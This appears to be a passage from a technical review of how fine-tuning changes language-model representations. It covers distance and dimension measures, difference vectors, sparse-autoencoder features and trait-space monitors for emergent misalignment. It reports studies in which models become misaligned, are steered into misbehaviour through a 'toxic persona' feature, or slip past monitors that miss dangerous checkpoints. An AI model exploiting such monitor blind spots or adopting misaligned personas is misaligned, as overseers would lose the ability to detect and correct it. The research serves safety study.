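### Divergence in output probabilities

Comparing output probabilities avoids the problem of raw units. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, did this for 66 pairs of fine-tuned and base models. They computed the log-probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 texts. From these values they subtracted each model's average over the texts and each text's average over the models. If $q_i$ is the resulting list for model $i$ and $N$ is the number of texts, then

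$$\text{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx\frac{\|q_i-q_j\|^2}{2N}$$

Dividing by the average length of a text gives a result in bits per byte. The measure needs no hidden states, so width and depth don't affect its units. Kishino and colleagues used it to compare many kinds of change on one scale:

| Comparison | Divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M with different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
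| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.40 |
| Before and after quantisation to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Before and after quantisation to 4 bits | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

The last five values are medians. As expected, fine-tuned models stay much closer to their base than to unrelated models. Surprisingly, 8-bit quantisation changed the output probabilities slightly more than fine-tuning did, even though it usually has little effect on what a model can do. By contrast, in Raju's tests, which used hidden states and different models, 8-bit quantisation caused a drift of about 2% or less, while the instruction-tuned models averaged 25%.

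The choice of texts probably explains part of this disagreement. Kishino and colleagues used extracts from the Pile, a general collection of pretraining text. A model that has learned to answer questions or refuse requests may still assign ordinary prose much the same probability as before, so 0.40 bits per byte doesn't measure how much its behaviour as an assistant has changed. The median also pools models of all sizes, so it can't show whether larger ones change less.

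### Effective dimension after each stage of training

Fine-tuning can also change how many directions the hidden states use. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this with two quantities. The first, RankMe, is a form of effective dimension. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal component and $d$ is the width, then

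$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

RankMe and the participation ratio are both 20 when 20 directions share the variance equally. They differ when the variance is spread unevenly, because RankMe gives more weight to directions with little variance. If one direction has half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, RankMe is 20, but the participation ratio is about 4.

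The second quantity describes how quickly the variance falls from one component to the next. Li and colleagues fit the curve $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th component. With $\alpha=1$, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with $\alpha=2$ it has a hundredth. A larger $\alpha$ therefore means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The decay rate $\alpha$ is more suitable than RankMe for comparing models of different widths, because RankMe cannot exceed the width and $\alpha$ has no such limit.

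Neither quantity changes when all the hidden states are translated or rotated together, so fine-tuning could move every hidden state a long way, or replace one set of directions with another, without affecting either.

Li and colleagues measured both on the last token's hidden state at the final layer, using 15,000 web texts. They followed one 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through three stages of fine-tuning:

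1. SFT increased RankMe.
2. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, increased it further.
3. RL with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether a maths answer is correct, reduced it.

Li and colleagues compared models of different sizes only during pretraining. In models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the representations went through the same three phases in the same order: a rapid collapse onto a few directions, an expansion and then a contraction. For fine-tuning, the study has a full sequence from only one model, so it is unknown whether the representations of a smaller or larger model would expand and contract in the same way.

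They link the contraction during RL to less varied answers. After 2,400 steps of RL, the model solved more of a set of competition maths problems than its predecessor when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256 attempts. Cheng and colleagues found a similar narrowing in Qwen3-14B. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions, and RL reduced the average number of distinct strategies from 3.24 to 2.66.

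But RL didn't always narrow what the model could do. In the same experiment, 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, and a fall in RankMe alone would be a poor predictor of lost abilities.

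Another of their tests is relevant to PCA shift, which uses only the first two principal components. They removed the 10 principal components with the most variance from the final hidden states of several models and tested them on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 83.8% to 84.9% in Pythia-1B and from 97.0% to 96.6% in OLMo-2-7B. When they kept only those 10 components, accuracy fell to 22.5% and 15.5%. Nearly all the information useful for this task therefore lay outside the directions with the most variance.

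### Base model, data, recipe and size

The models that *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) compares at three sizes illustrate why comparisons of released models can't separate size from base model, data and recipe:

| Size | Base model | RL model | SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleRL-Zoo | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |

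The 7B base model is specialised in maths, while the 14B one is general, and the RL recipes also differ. Any difference between the RL models at these sizes could therefore come from the base model, the recipe or size. Comparing 1.5B with 7B involves fewer confounds, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Even the S1.1 pair, which has the same training data at both sizes, doesn't isolate the effect of size. Both starting models had already been through pretraining and chat training, and the same examples can change a wide model by a different amount than a narrow one. In Raju's 23 pairs, drift depended more on model family than on size, which suggests that such differences can easily hide an effect of size or create a false one.

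The order of training stages similarly complicates comparisons of SFT with RL. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows OLMo-2-7B through SFT, DPO and RL on tests of whether it can recall information from its prompt. A classifier's accuracy at reading the relevant information from the hidden states rose from 78.7% to 95.3% during SFT and then levelled off. The model failed 194 times in 400 before SFT, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. SFT may have had the largest effect only because it came first, when there was most to improve. The contraction in Tülu 3.1 may also depend on the order of stages, since RL began only after SFT and DPO had expanded the representations.

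## Identifying what changed with activation differences and sparse features

To learn whether fine-tuning taught a model about baking or made it more willing to deceive, researchers need more than a distance or similarity score. They examine the change in its representations, either as a vector that they translate into words or as a list of interpretable features. These methods are good at identifying the subject of a short, narrow fine-tune. They are less reliable for broad training, and none yet allows a fair comparison between models of different sizes.

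### Reading a difference vector

Suppose $N$ texts go through a model before and after fine-tuning, and $h_{i,j}$ is the hidden state at token position $j$ of text $i$. The average difference at that position is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\big)$$

The length of this vector is the centroid distance, and its direction can show what the model learned. CKA and other centred measures discard this shift.

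Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, computed it at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They interpreted it in two ways:

- **As tokens.** The simplest method treats the vector as a final hidden state and converts it into token scores in the usual way. A method called Patchscope worked better. It uses a prompt made of repeated words, such as "man → man", that ends in a placeholder. Researchers replace the placeholder's hidden state with the scaled difference vector. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to produce words related to the vector.
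- **By steering.** Researchers add a multiple of the vector to the hidden state of every token while the model writes, then read the result.

For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

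### An agent that guesses the training data

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 had trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as bad baking advice;
- six had trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which causes emergent misalignment;
- six had learned a guessing game in which the model hides a word and gives hints;
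- one had acquired a fondness for cats from training on number sequences.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the kind of training. To test whether this information was useful, Minder and colleagues gave the tokens and some steered text to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A second agent received ordinary answers instead of the tokens and steered text, and could also send prompts. Another language model graded both agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

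| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difference vectors | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With difference vectors | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without difference vectors | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap at a grade of 2 is large and convincing. The thirtyfold gap at a grade of 4 is less precise, because the second agent almost never reached that grade. A grade of 2 also required little. For the emergent misalignment models, an agent could earn it by naming the topic, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was harmful. From the difference vectors alone, the agent reliably detected misaligned training data or odd behaviour in only three of those six models.

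### Whether the trace depends on size

Minder and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the grades, with terms for the agent, the grader, the number of prompts and the model under investigation. Most differences between the investigated models were indistinguishable from zero, and only Gemma-2-9B scored modestly lower. There was therefore no clear trend with model size from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

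This is evidence that the method works on models of different sizes, but not that fine-tuning shifts the hidden states of small and large models equally. Before interpreting a difference vector, Minder and colleagues rescaled it to the typical length of the model's hidden states, which removes information about how large the shift was. Model size was also confounded with the type of training, since the 32-billion-parameter model learned only false facts and Gemma-2-9B learned only the guessing game.

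### Overfitting and ordinary data

Surprisingly, training on baking documents changes the hidden states at the start of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document has the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by favouring that subject whatever the input is.

To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned hidden state that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

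$$h' = h^{\text{after}}+P\,(h^{\text{before}}-h^{\text{after}}),\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

This made three fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters worse at predicting their training documents. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. Gemma-3-1B got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

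Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. One ordinary document for every ten about false facts weakened it substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above a grade of 2. Some of this reduction came from weaker learning. In Llama-3.2-1B, the trace fell to its baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

More worryingly, when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the harmful advice used to induce emergent misalignment, the trace weakened but the models remained misaligned nearly as often. A weak trace is therefore not good evidence that a fine-tune was harmless.

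They also found little when they used the method to compare base models with their chat versions, even though chat training changes behaviour far more than training on baking documents does. They conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy test cases for such methods.

### How a sparse autoencoder compares two models

An average difference vector combines everything that changed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can separate the change into parts. One common version computes

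$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state and $z$ lists how active each feature is. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $h$, and training makes the two as close as possible. The SAE has many more features than $h$ has coordinates, typically tens of thousands or more, but only about 100 are active at once. This encourages each feature to stand for something specific, such as Python code or sarcasm.

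To compare a model with its fine-tuned version, researchers run the same prompts through both and pass all the hidden states through the same sparse autoencoder (SAE). The change in feature $i$ is its average activity after fine-tuning minus its average before. They then look up what the feature usually responds to, often using a description written by another language model.

### Similar hidden states, different features

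*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used this approach to show how much a raw similarity score can miss. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma-3-1B, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, doing mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The next table gives the cosine similarity between each fine-tuned model and the original at layer 22 of 26, for both the hidden states and their SAE features.

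| Training task | Hidden states | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The last row reflects only 50 training examples, against 2,000 in the others.

For example, suppose every hidden state has a shared component of length 100, and one state also contains a feature of strength 10. If fine-tuning replaces this feature with another of the same strength in a perpendicular direction, the cosine between the old and new hidden states is 0.99. But an SAE can absorb the shared component into $b_{\text{dec}}$, and then the cosine between the two lists of features is 0.

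However, the hidden states changed more than the first column suggests. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of their length. An SAE can also exaggerate a change, because a tiny change in the hidden state may switch on a feature that was just below the cutoff. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original hidden states would show how much of the drop in feature similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

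Chopra also applied PCA to the differences after subtracting their average. In layer 7, the leading direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the remaining variance, depending on the task. In layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17 to 33%, so the changes there were more varied.

One of Chopra's main conclusions is that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects early layers. The evidence is a count of features that switch on or off when one moves the hidden states along unusually disruptive directions. For the refusal task, the count was 30 in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the analysis kept ten features per direction, so these counts only show that three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22 passed the cutoff. The feature similarities suggest that refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7. Similarity after training was 0.898 in layer 7 and 0.707 in layer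 22, the same pattern as for the other tasks.

### Old features in new contexts

Fine-tuning may change which features are active without creating new ones. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen base and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the base models and applied them to the chat models.

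The SAEs transferred fairly well. Switching from web text to conversations raised the share of variance they failed to reconstruct by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better. The Qwen models showed little loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

An SAE might transfer only because the two models' hidden states are almost the same. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at tokens where the cosine similarity between the two states was below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10 to 50% were active in both. The SAE's squared error on the chat model's hidden state was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' states.

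That ratio shows that the base model's features capture some of the change, because it would be at least 1 if they captured nothing beyond the base model's own state. But an error half as large as the whole change could easily include features that the SAE lacks. The results are therefore stronger evidence that fine-tuning reuses old features than that it adds no new ones.

The clearest case is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Galichin and colleagues first computed a refusal direction by subtracting the chat model's average hidden state for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. Then they tried to rebuild that direction from the base model's SAE features:

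1. Measure how much more active each feature is on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models.
2. For each model, select the $k$ features with the largest difference.
3. Find the combination of the selected features' directions, with no negative weights, that comes closest to the refusal direction.
4. Remove the rebuilt direction from the chat model's hidden states and test whether it still refuses harmful requests. Then add the direction and test whether the model refuses harmless ones.

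With 64 features, the results were as follows:

| | Selected in the chat model | Selected in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Without any intervention, nearly all the answers to harmful requests were safe. Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's selection was as effective as removing the true refusal direction, although the cosine between the two was only 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the squared length. Only five features appeared in both selections. All the features came from an SAE that had never processed the chat model's hidden states, which suggests that safety training connected existing features to harmful requests.

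As in Raju's comparisons, prompt format is a confound, because only the chat model received the requests in a chat template.

### The features behind emergent misalignment

The best-known use of SAEs to study fine-tuning comes from OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice or insecure code and looked for features that could explain the resulting misbehaviour. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer, using part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, and narrowed the features down in stages:

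1. They ran 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers through the original and fine-tuned models.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.
4. They interpreted the ten features by reading the texts that activated them most.

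The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a new persona. Several of the other features involve sarcasm. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour.

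The size of a feature's change was again a poor indicator of its importance. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase in activity, and none of the nine features above it made the final list of ten. Another feature on that list ranked 573rd, so a researcher who examined only the features that changed most would have missed it.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, the feature became more active with only 5% incorrect data, while misaligned answers first appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They found the feature using prompts chosen because they elicit misalignment, which would be a problem when nobody knows what to look for. But when they ranked features by their activity on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were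 still among the top 100. They did not test whether someone without the misalignment prompts could have shown which of those 100 mattered.

### Persona features in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open models, using a copy of each model fine-tuned on good advice in the same field as the reference. From the 200 features that increased most in each field, they selected about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested harm, manipulation or sarcasm, together with some features that had decreased. They then steered the well-behaved models with these features.

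| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |

Features chosen at random from the same 200 almost never caused misalignment, so the descriptions were useful. The size of a feature's increase did not correlate with how well steering worked in any of the models.

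The steering rates rise with model size, but this is weak evidence that persona features are more powerful in larger models. Three of the models are nearly the same size. The SAEs for the two Gemma models came from Google and those for the other two models came from a different group, so the better results in Gemma may come from better SAEs. Each rate is also the highest found in a search over many features and steering strengths.

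Vetter and colleagues also found that a persona feature can become more active without making a model misaligned. They searched a million web pages for the ones that most activated each harmful feature, then trained the models on those pages. The targeted feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but human-written pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written on the same subjects did cause it, at rates of up to 10%. An increase in a persona feature is therefore better treated as a reason to test a model's behaviour than as proof that it is misaligned.

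### Crosscoders and features that only look new

An SAE trained before fine-tuning has no features for concepts that appear only afterwards. Crosscoders try to solve this problem by training one set of features on both models at once. Each feature has a single activity $f_i$ for a given token but two directions, one per model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

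If $d_i^{\text{base}}$ has a length near zero and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$ does not, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

This can be an illusion. In an earlier paper, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that many "chat-only" features were artefacts of the L1 penalty, which the original crosscoders used to keep most features inactive. The penalty grows with a feature's activity and the lengths of its two directions, and it can mislead researchers in two ways:

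- **Complete shrinkage.** A feature matters a little in the base model, but the penalty outweighs the benefit of representing it there, so training shrinks its base direction to zero.
- **Latent decoupling.** The base model has the same concept, but the crosscoder represents it there with a different combination of features.

To detect these errors, they checked whether a supposedly absent feature could still help to reconstruct the base model's hidden states, and it often could. A crosscoder that directly limits the number of active features, instead of using an L1 penalty, found fewer chat-only features but made almost none of these errors. The same errors appeared in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned with RL.

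### Comparing features across sizes

An SAE trained on the original model can be inaccurate on the fine-tuned one, and its errors can look like changes in the model. For example, if fine-tuning slightly rotates a feature's direction, the SAE might show a weaker feature or a different one, even though the model still uses the concept in the same way. Wang and colleagues expected their SAE to remain accurate because the fine-tuning was brief, and they suggested crosscoders for longer training. Checking the reconstruction error on both models is a sensible first step, but the average error can be low even when the SAE misses a rare feature that matters for safety.

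An SAE built for hidden states of width 2,048 can't process those of width 4,096, so models of these different sizes each need their own SAE, and feature 500 in one has no connection to feature 500 in the other. Researchers can match features by how similarly they respond to the same texts, or train a crosscoder on both models, since its directions for each model can have different widths. With either method, a concept that one feature covers in the small model may be split across several in the large one.

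Even simple counts depend on the SAE. After Chopra fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B to call tools, about 43% of the most disrupted layer 22 features in a 16,000-feature SAE seemed unrelated to any assistant ability, compared with 12% in a 262,000-feature SAE. The model and the fine-tuning were the same, so a similar gap between a small model and a large one could come entirely from their SAEs.

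## Measuring movement along safety-relevant directions

As the eight-point example showed, cosine distance can be small even when a movement matters. If fine-tuning moves a hidden state of length 100 by a distance of 3, at right angles to the original vector, the cosine between the old and new states is about 0.99955. But if the movement lies along a direction tied to misalignment, and ordinary prompts differ by only about 0.5 along that direction, then 3 is a very large change. Researchers who already know which behaviour worries them can choose a direction for it in advance and measure movement only along that direction.

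### Projections and standard deviations

Let $d$ be a direction of length 1, such as a difference of averages divided by its own length. The projection of a hidden state $h$ onto it is $h\cdot d$. Fine-tuning shifts the average projection by

$$\Delta s=(\mu_Y-\mu_X)\cdot d$$

which is the part of the centroid's movement that lies along $d$. Its sign shows whether the hidden states moved towards the behaviour or away from it.

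The shift is in raw units, so it helps to divide it by $\sigma_d$, the standard deviation of the original model's projections over ordinary prompts:

$$z=\frac{\Delta s}{\sigma_d}$$

With a shift of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, $z$ is 6. If the projections follow a normal distribution, the average projection after fine-tuning is higher than all but about one in a billion were before. Rescaling all the hidden states doesn't affect $z$, but the choice of prompts does. If more varied prompts raised the standard deviation to 5, the same shift would give a $z$ of 0.6.

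### A monitor based on seven traits

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used projections to detect emergent misalignment while a model was still training. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Their method works as follows:

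1. For each trait, write five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it. Pair each with 30 questions and record the original model's hidden state at the last input token, at one chosen layer.
2. Subtract the average for the discouraging prompts from the average for the encouraging ones, and scale the result to length 1.
3. Every 10 training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average their hidden states and project the average onto the seven directions.
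4. Subtract the original model's projections and divide by the length of its average hidden state. This gives a drift vector of seven numbers.
5. Use a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the drift vector. Flag the checkpoint if the prediction is above 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned with LoRA. For each model, they trained a random forest on fine-tuning runs from four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some compliant answers to harmful requests, and school mathematics. They tested it on runs from three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The number sequences did not cause emergent misalignment in these models.

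In a PCA of the final drift vectors from the 48 calibration runs, the first component explained 78.6% of the variance. Movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Because the seven trait directions overlap, the first component would be expected to explain more than one seventh of the variance even if the movements were random. With random movements of the same size, it explained 54.5% or more one time in 20. Correcting for the overlap lowered the observed figure to 56.9% for the four models together, but it stayed between 67% and 98% within each model.

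The pattern also appeared in the full hidden-state space, without the traits. The first principal component explained 37 to 78% of the variance between runs, depending on the model, and the first five together explained at least 96.9%. PCA can therefore find real structure in the effects of fine-tuning. But this analysis applied PCA to the changes caused by fine-tuning, so it doesn't validate PCA shift, which takes its axes from the original model.

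### How well the monitor worked

The test runs produced 468 checkpoints. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met this threshold. The next table compares the seven traits with other inputs to the predictor. AUROC is the probability that a dangerous checkpoint gets a higher prediction than a safe one.

| Input | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
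|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main axis of the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| One direction for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Centroid distance | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven principal components of the movement | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Features of a small SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of directions mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because the SAE tested had only 256 features and took a few seconds to train.

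Centroid distance ranked checkpoints nearly as well as the seven traits did, with an AUROC of 0.959. This is better than the example of a movement of 3 in 100 would suggest, probably because these fine-tunes moved the hidden states a long way, so a general measure could detect much of the change.

The error rates of about 2% depend heavily on the calibration data. Both test datasets that caused misalignment consisted of harmful advice, and so did one of the calibration datasets. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. They then calibrated without any harmful advice but with a dataset that encourages recklessness in extreme sports. This monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the harmful-advice runs, compared with 68% when they also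 left out the sports data. The monitor seems to need examples of the same model becoming misaligned, though not necessarily on the same subject.

It also doesn't give much advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misaligned behaviour in 16, earlier in four and later in four. Its main advantage is that it takes less compute, since it needs only a forward pass over 115 prompts, whereas a behavioural test has to generate answers and have another model grade them.

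Nghiem and colleagues also ran the kind of harmless comparison that an earlier section recommended. They trained each model twice on the same extreme-sports prompts, once with reckless answers and once with safe ones:

| Model | Drift, reckless answers | Drift, safe answers | Misaligned, reckless answers | Misaligned, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 26.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.41 | 22.2% | 0% |
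| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 21.7% | 0% |

Drift is the length of the seven-number vector. It counts some movement more than once because the directions overlap. Harmless training moved Llama farther than harmful training moved any of the other three models, so no single limit on drift could work for all four. The pattern across the traits provided information that drift alone did not. Without recalibration, the monitors missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints in these runs and gave false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones, but in Qwen they missed four out of eight dangerous checkpoints.

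### Two 14-billion-parameter models and full fine-tuning

To test the monitor on larger models, Nghiem and colleagues extracted the seven directions again in Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, both with 14 billion parameters. They then compared a random forest trained on the four smaller models with one trained on the larger model's own runs.

| Model | Random forest trained on | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
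|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | the four smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Phi-4 | Phi-4 | 0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | the four smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 16.4% | 0% |

The failure in the larger Qwen model is surprising because the four smaller models include Qwen2.5-7B but none from Phi-4's family. A simpler linear predictor transferred better to Qwen but still missed 34.5%. Qwen and Phi-4 are the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them, and one would not have known in advance which needed recalibration.

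Full fine-tuning also disrupted the calibration. With LoRA, movement along the main axis built up over about 60 steps. With full fine-tuning, it levelled off by step 10, so its size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had developed. The direction of movement was nearly the same for both methods (a cosine of at least 0.91 on the harmful datasets). Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs still ranked the fully fine-tuned checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but predicted values that were too low and missed 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints.

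Two further tests show how drift can fail as a warning sign. In longer runs of 626 steps on harmless instructions, an alarm based only on the main axis would have gone off at about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the step count to the predictor's inputs reduced this to under 3% in every model. When training began from an already misaligned model, the original monitor never raised an alarm, because it measures change from the starting point and can't detect that the starting point was bad.

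### Removing a misalignment direction

A monitor's success shows that movement and misbehaviour occur together. To test whether a direction influences behaviour, researchers can remove it from the hidden states while the model writes:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

One team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, after which 18.8% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. When they added the resulting direction to a middle layer of the original chat model, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

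The team extracted the direction from a lighter fine-tune of the same model, which used nine rank-1 LoRA adapters. Removing it from that fine-tune lowered the share of misaligned answers from 11.25% to about 1%, or to 0% when they used each layer's own direction. Removing the same direction from a model trained on extreme-sports advice with 336 rank-32 LoRA adapters lowered the share from 20.2% to 4.5%. This is strong evidence that different harmful datasets affect a shared direction within one model.

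*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also reports that different misaligned fine-tunes converge on one linear representation. Its proposed explanation is that a model can learn to give bad advice only on the training topic, but general misalignment reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations.

The shared direction doesn't capture everything, though. A single rank-1 addition to one layer of Qwen2.5-14B caused misalignment. The addition changes the hidden state along only one vector, which had a cosine of 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer, so a movement of 100 along this vector would register as 4 along the misalignment direction. For comparison, two random directions in a space of width 5,120 typically have a cosine of about 0.014. The two vectors' effects on later layers were more alike, with a cosine of 0.42. Measuring projections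 at several later layers is therefore safer than measuring them only at the layer that training changed.

### Emergent misalignment from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters

In the same line of research, nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters all showed some emergent misalignment in their behaviour after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The rate was up to 9% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 18 to 39% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Larger models had a weak tendency to be more misaligned, but the Gemma models were clearly less misaligned than the others on every dataset.

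The Gemma exception may depend on the training recipe. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiment with reckless sports answers, Gemma 2 9B's rate was nearly three times Qwen2.5-7B's. In Vetter and colleagues' comparison of four models, the two Gemma models had the highest rates.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned on insecure code and, as a reference, on secure code. Misalignment relative to this reference rose with size (correlation 0.67), but only the two largest open chat models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. That leaves little evidence of a trend below 32 billion parameters. The paper also cites an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, although the result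 was not statistically significant.

They found that misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. A comparison at a fixed number of steps could therefore include one model that is not yet misaligned and another that already is. These studies of size measured only behaviour, so they do not show whether a larger model has to move farther along a misalignment direction to reach the same rate of misalignment.

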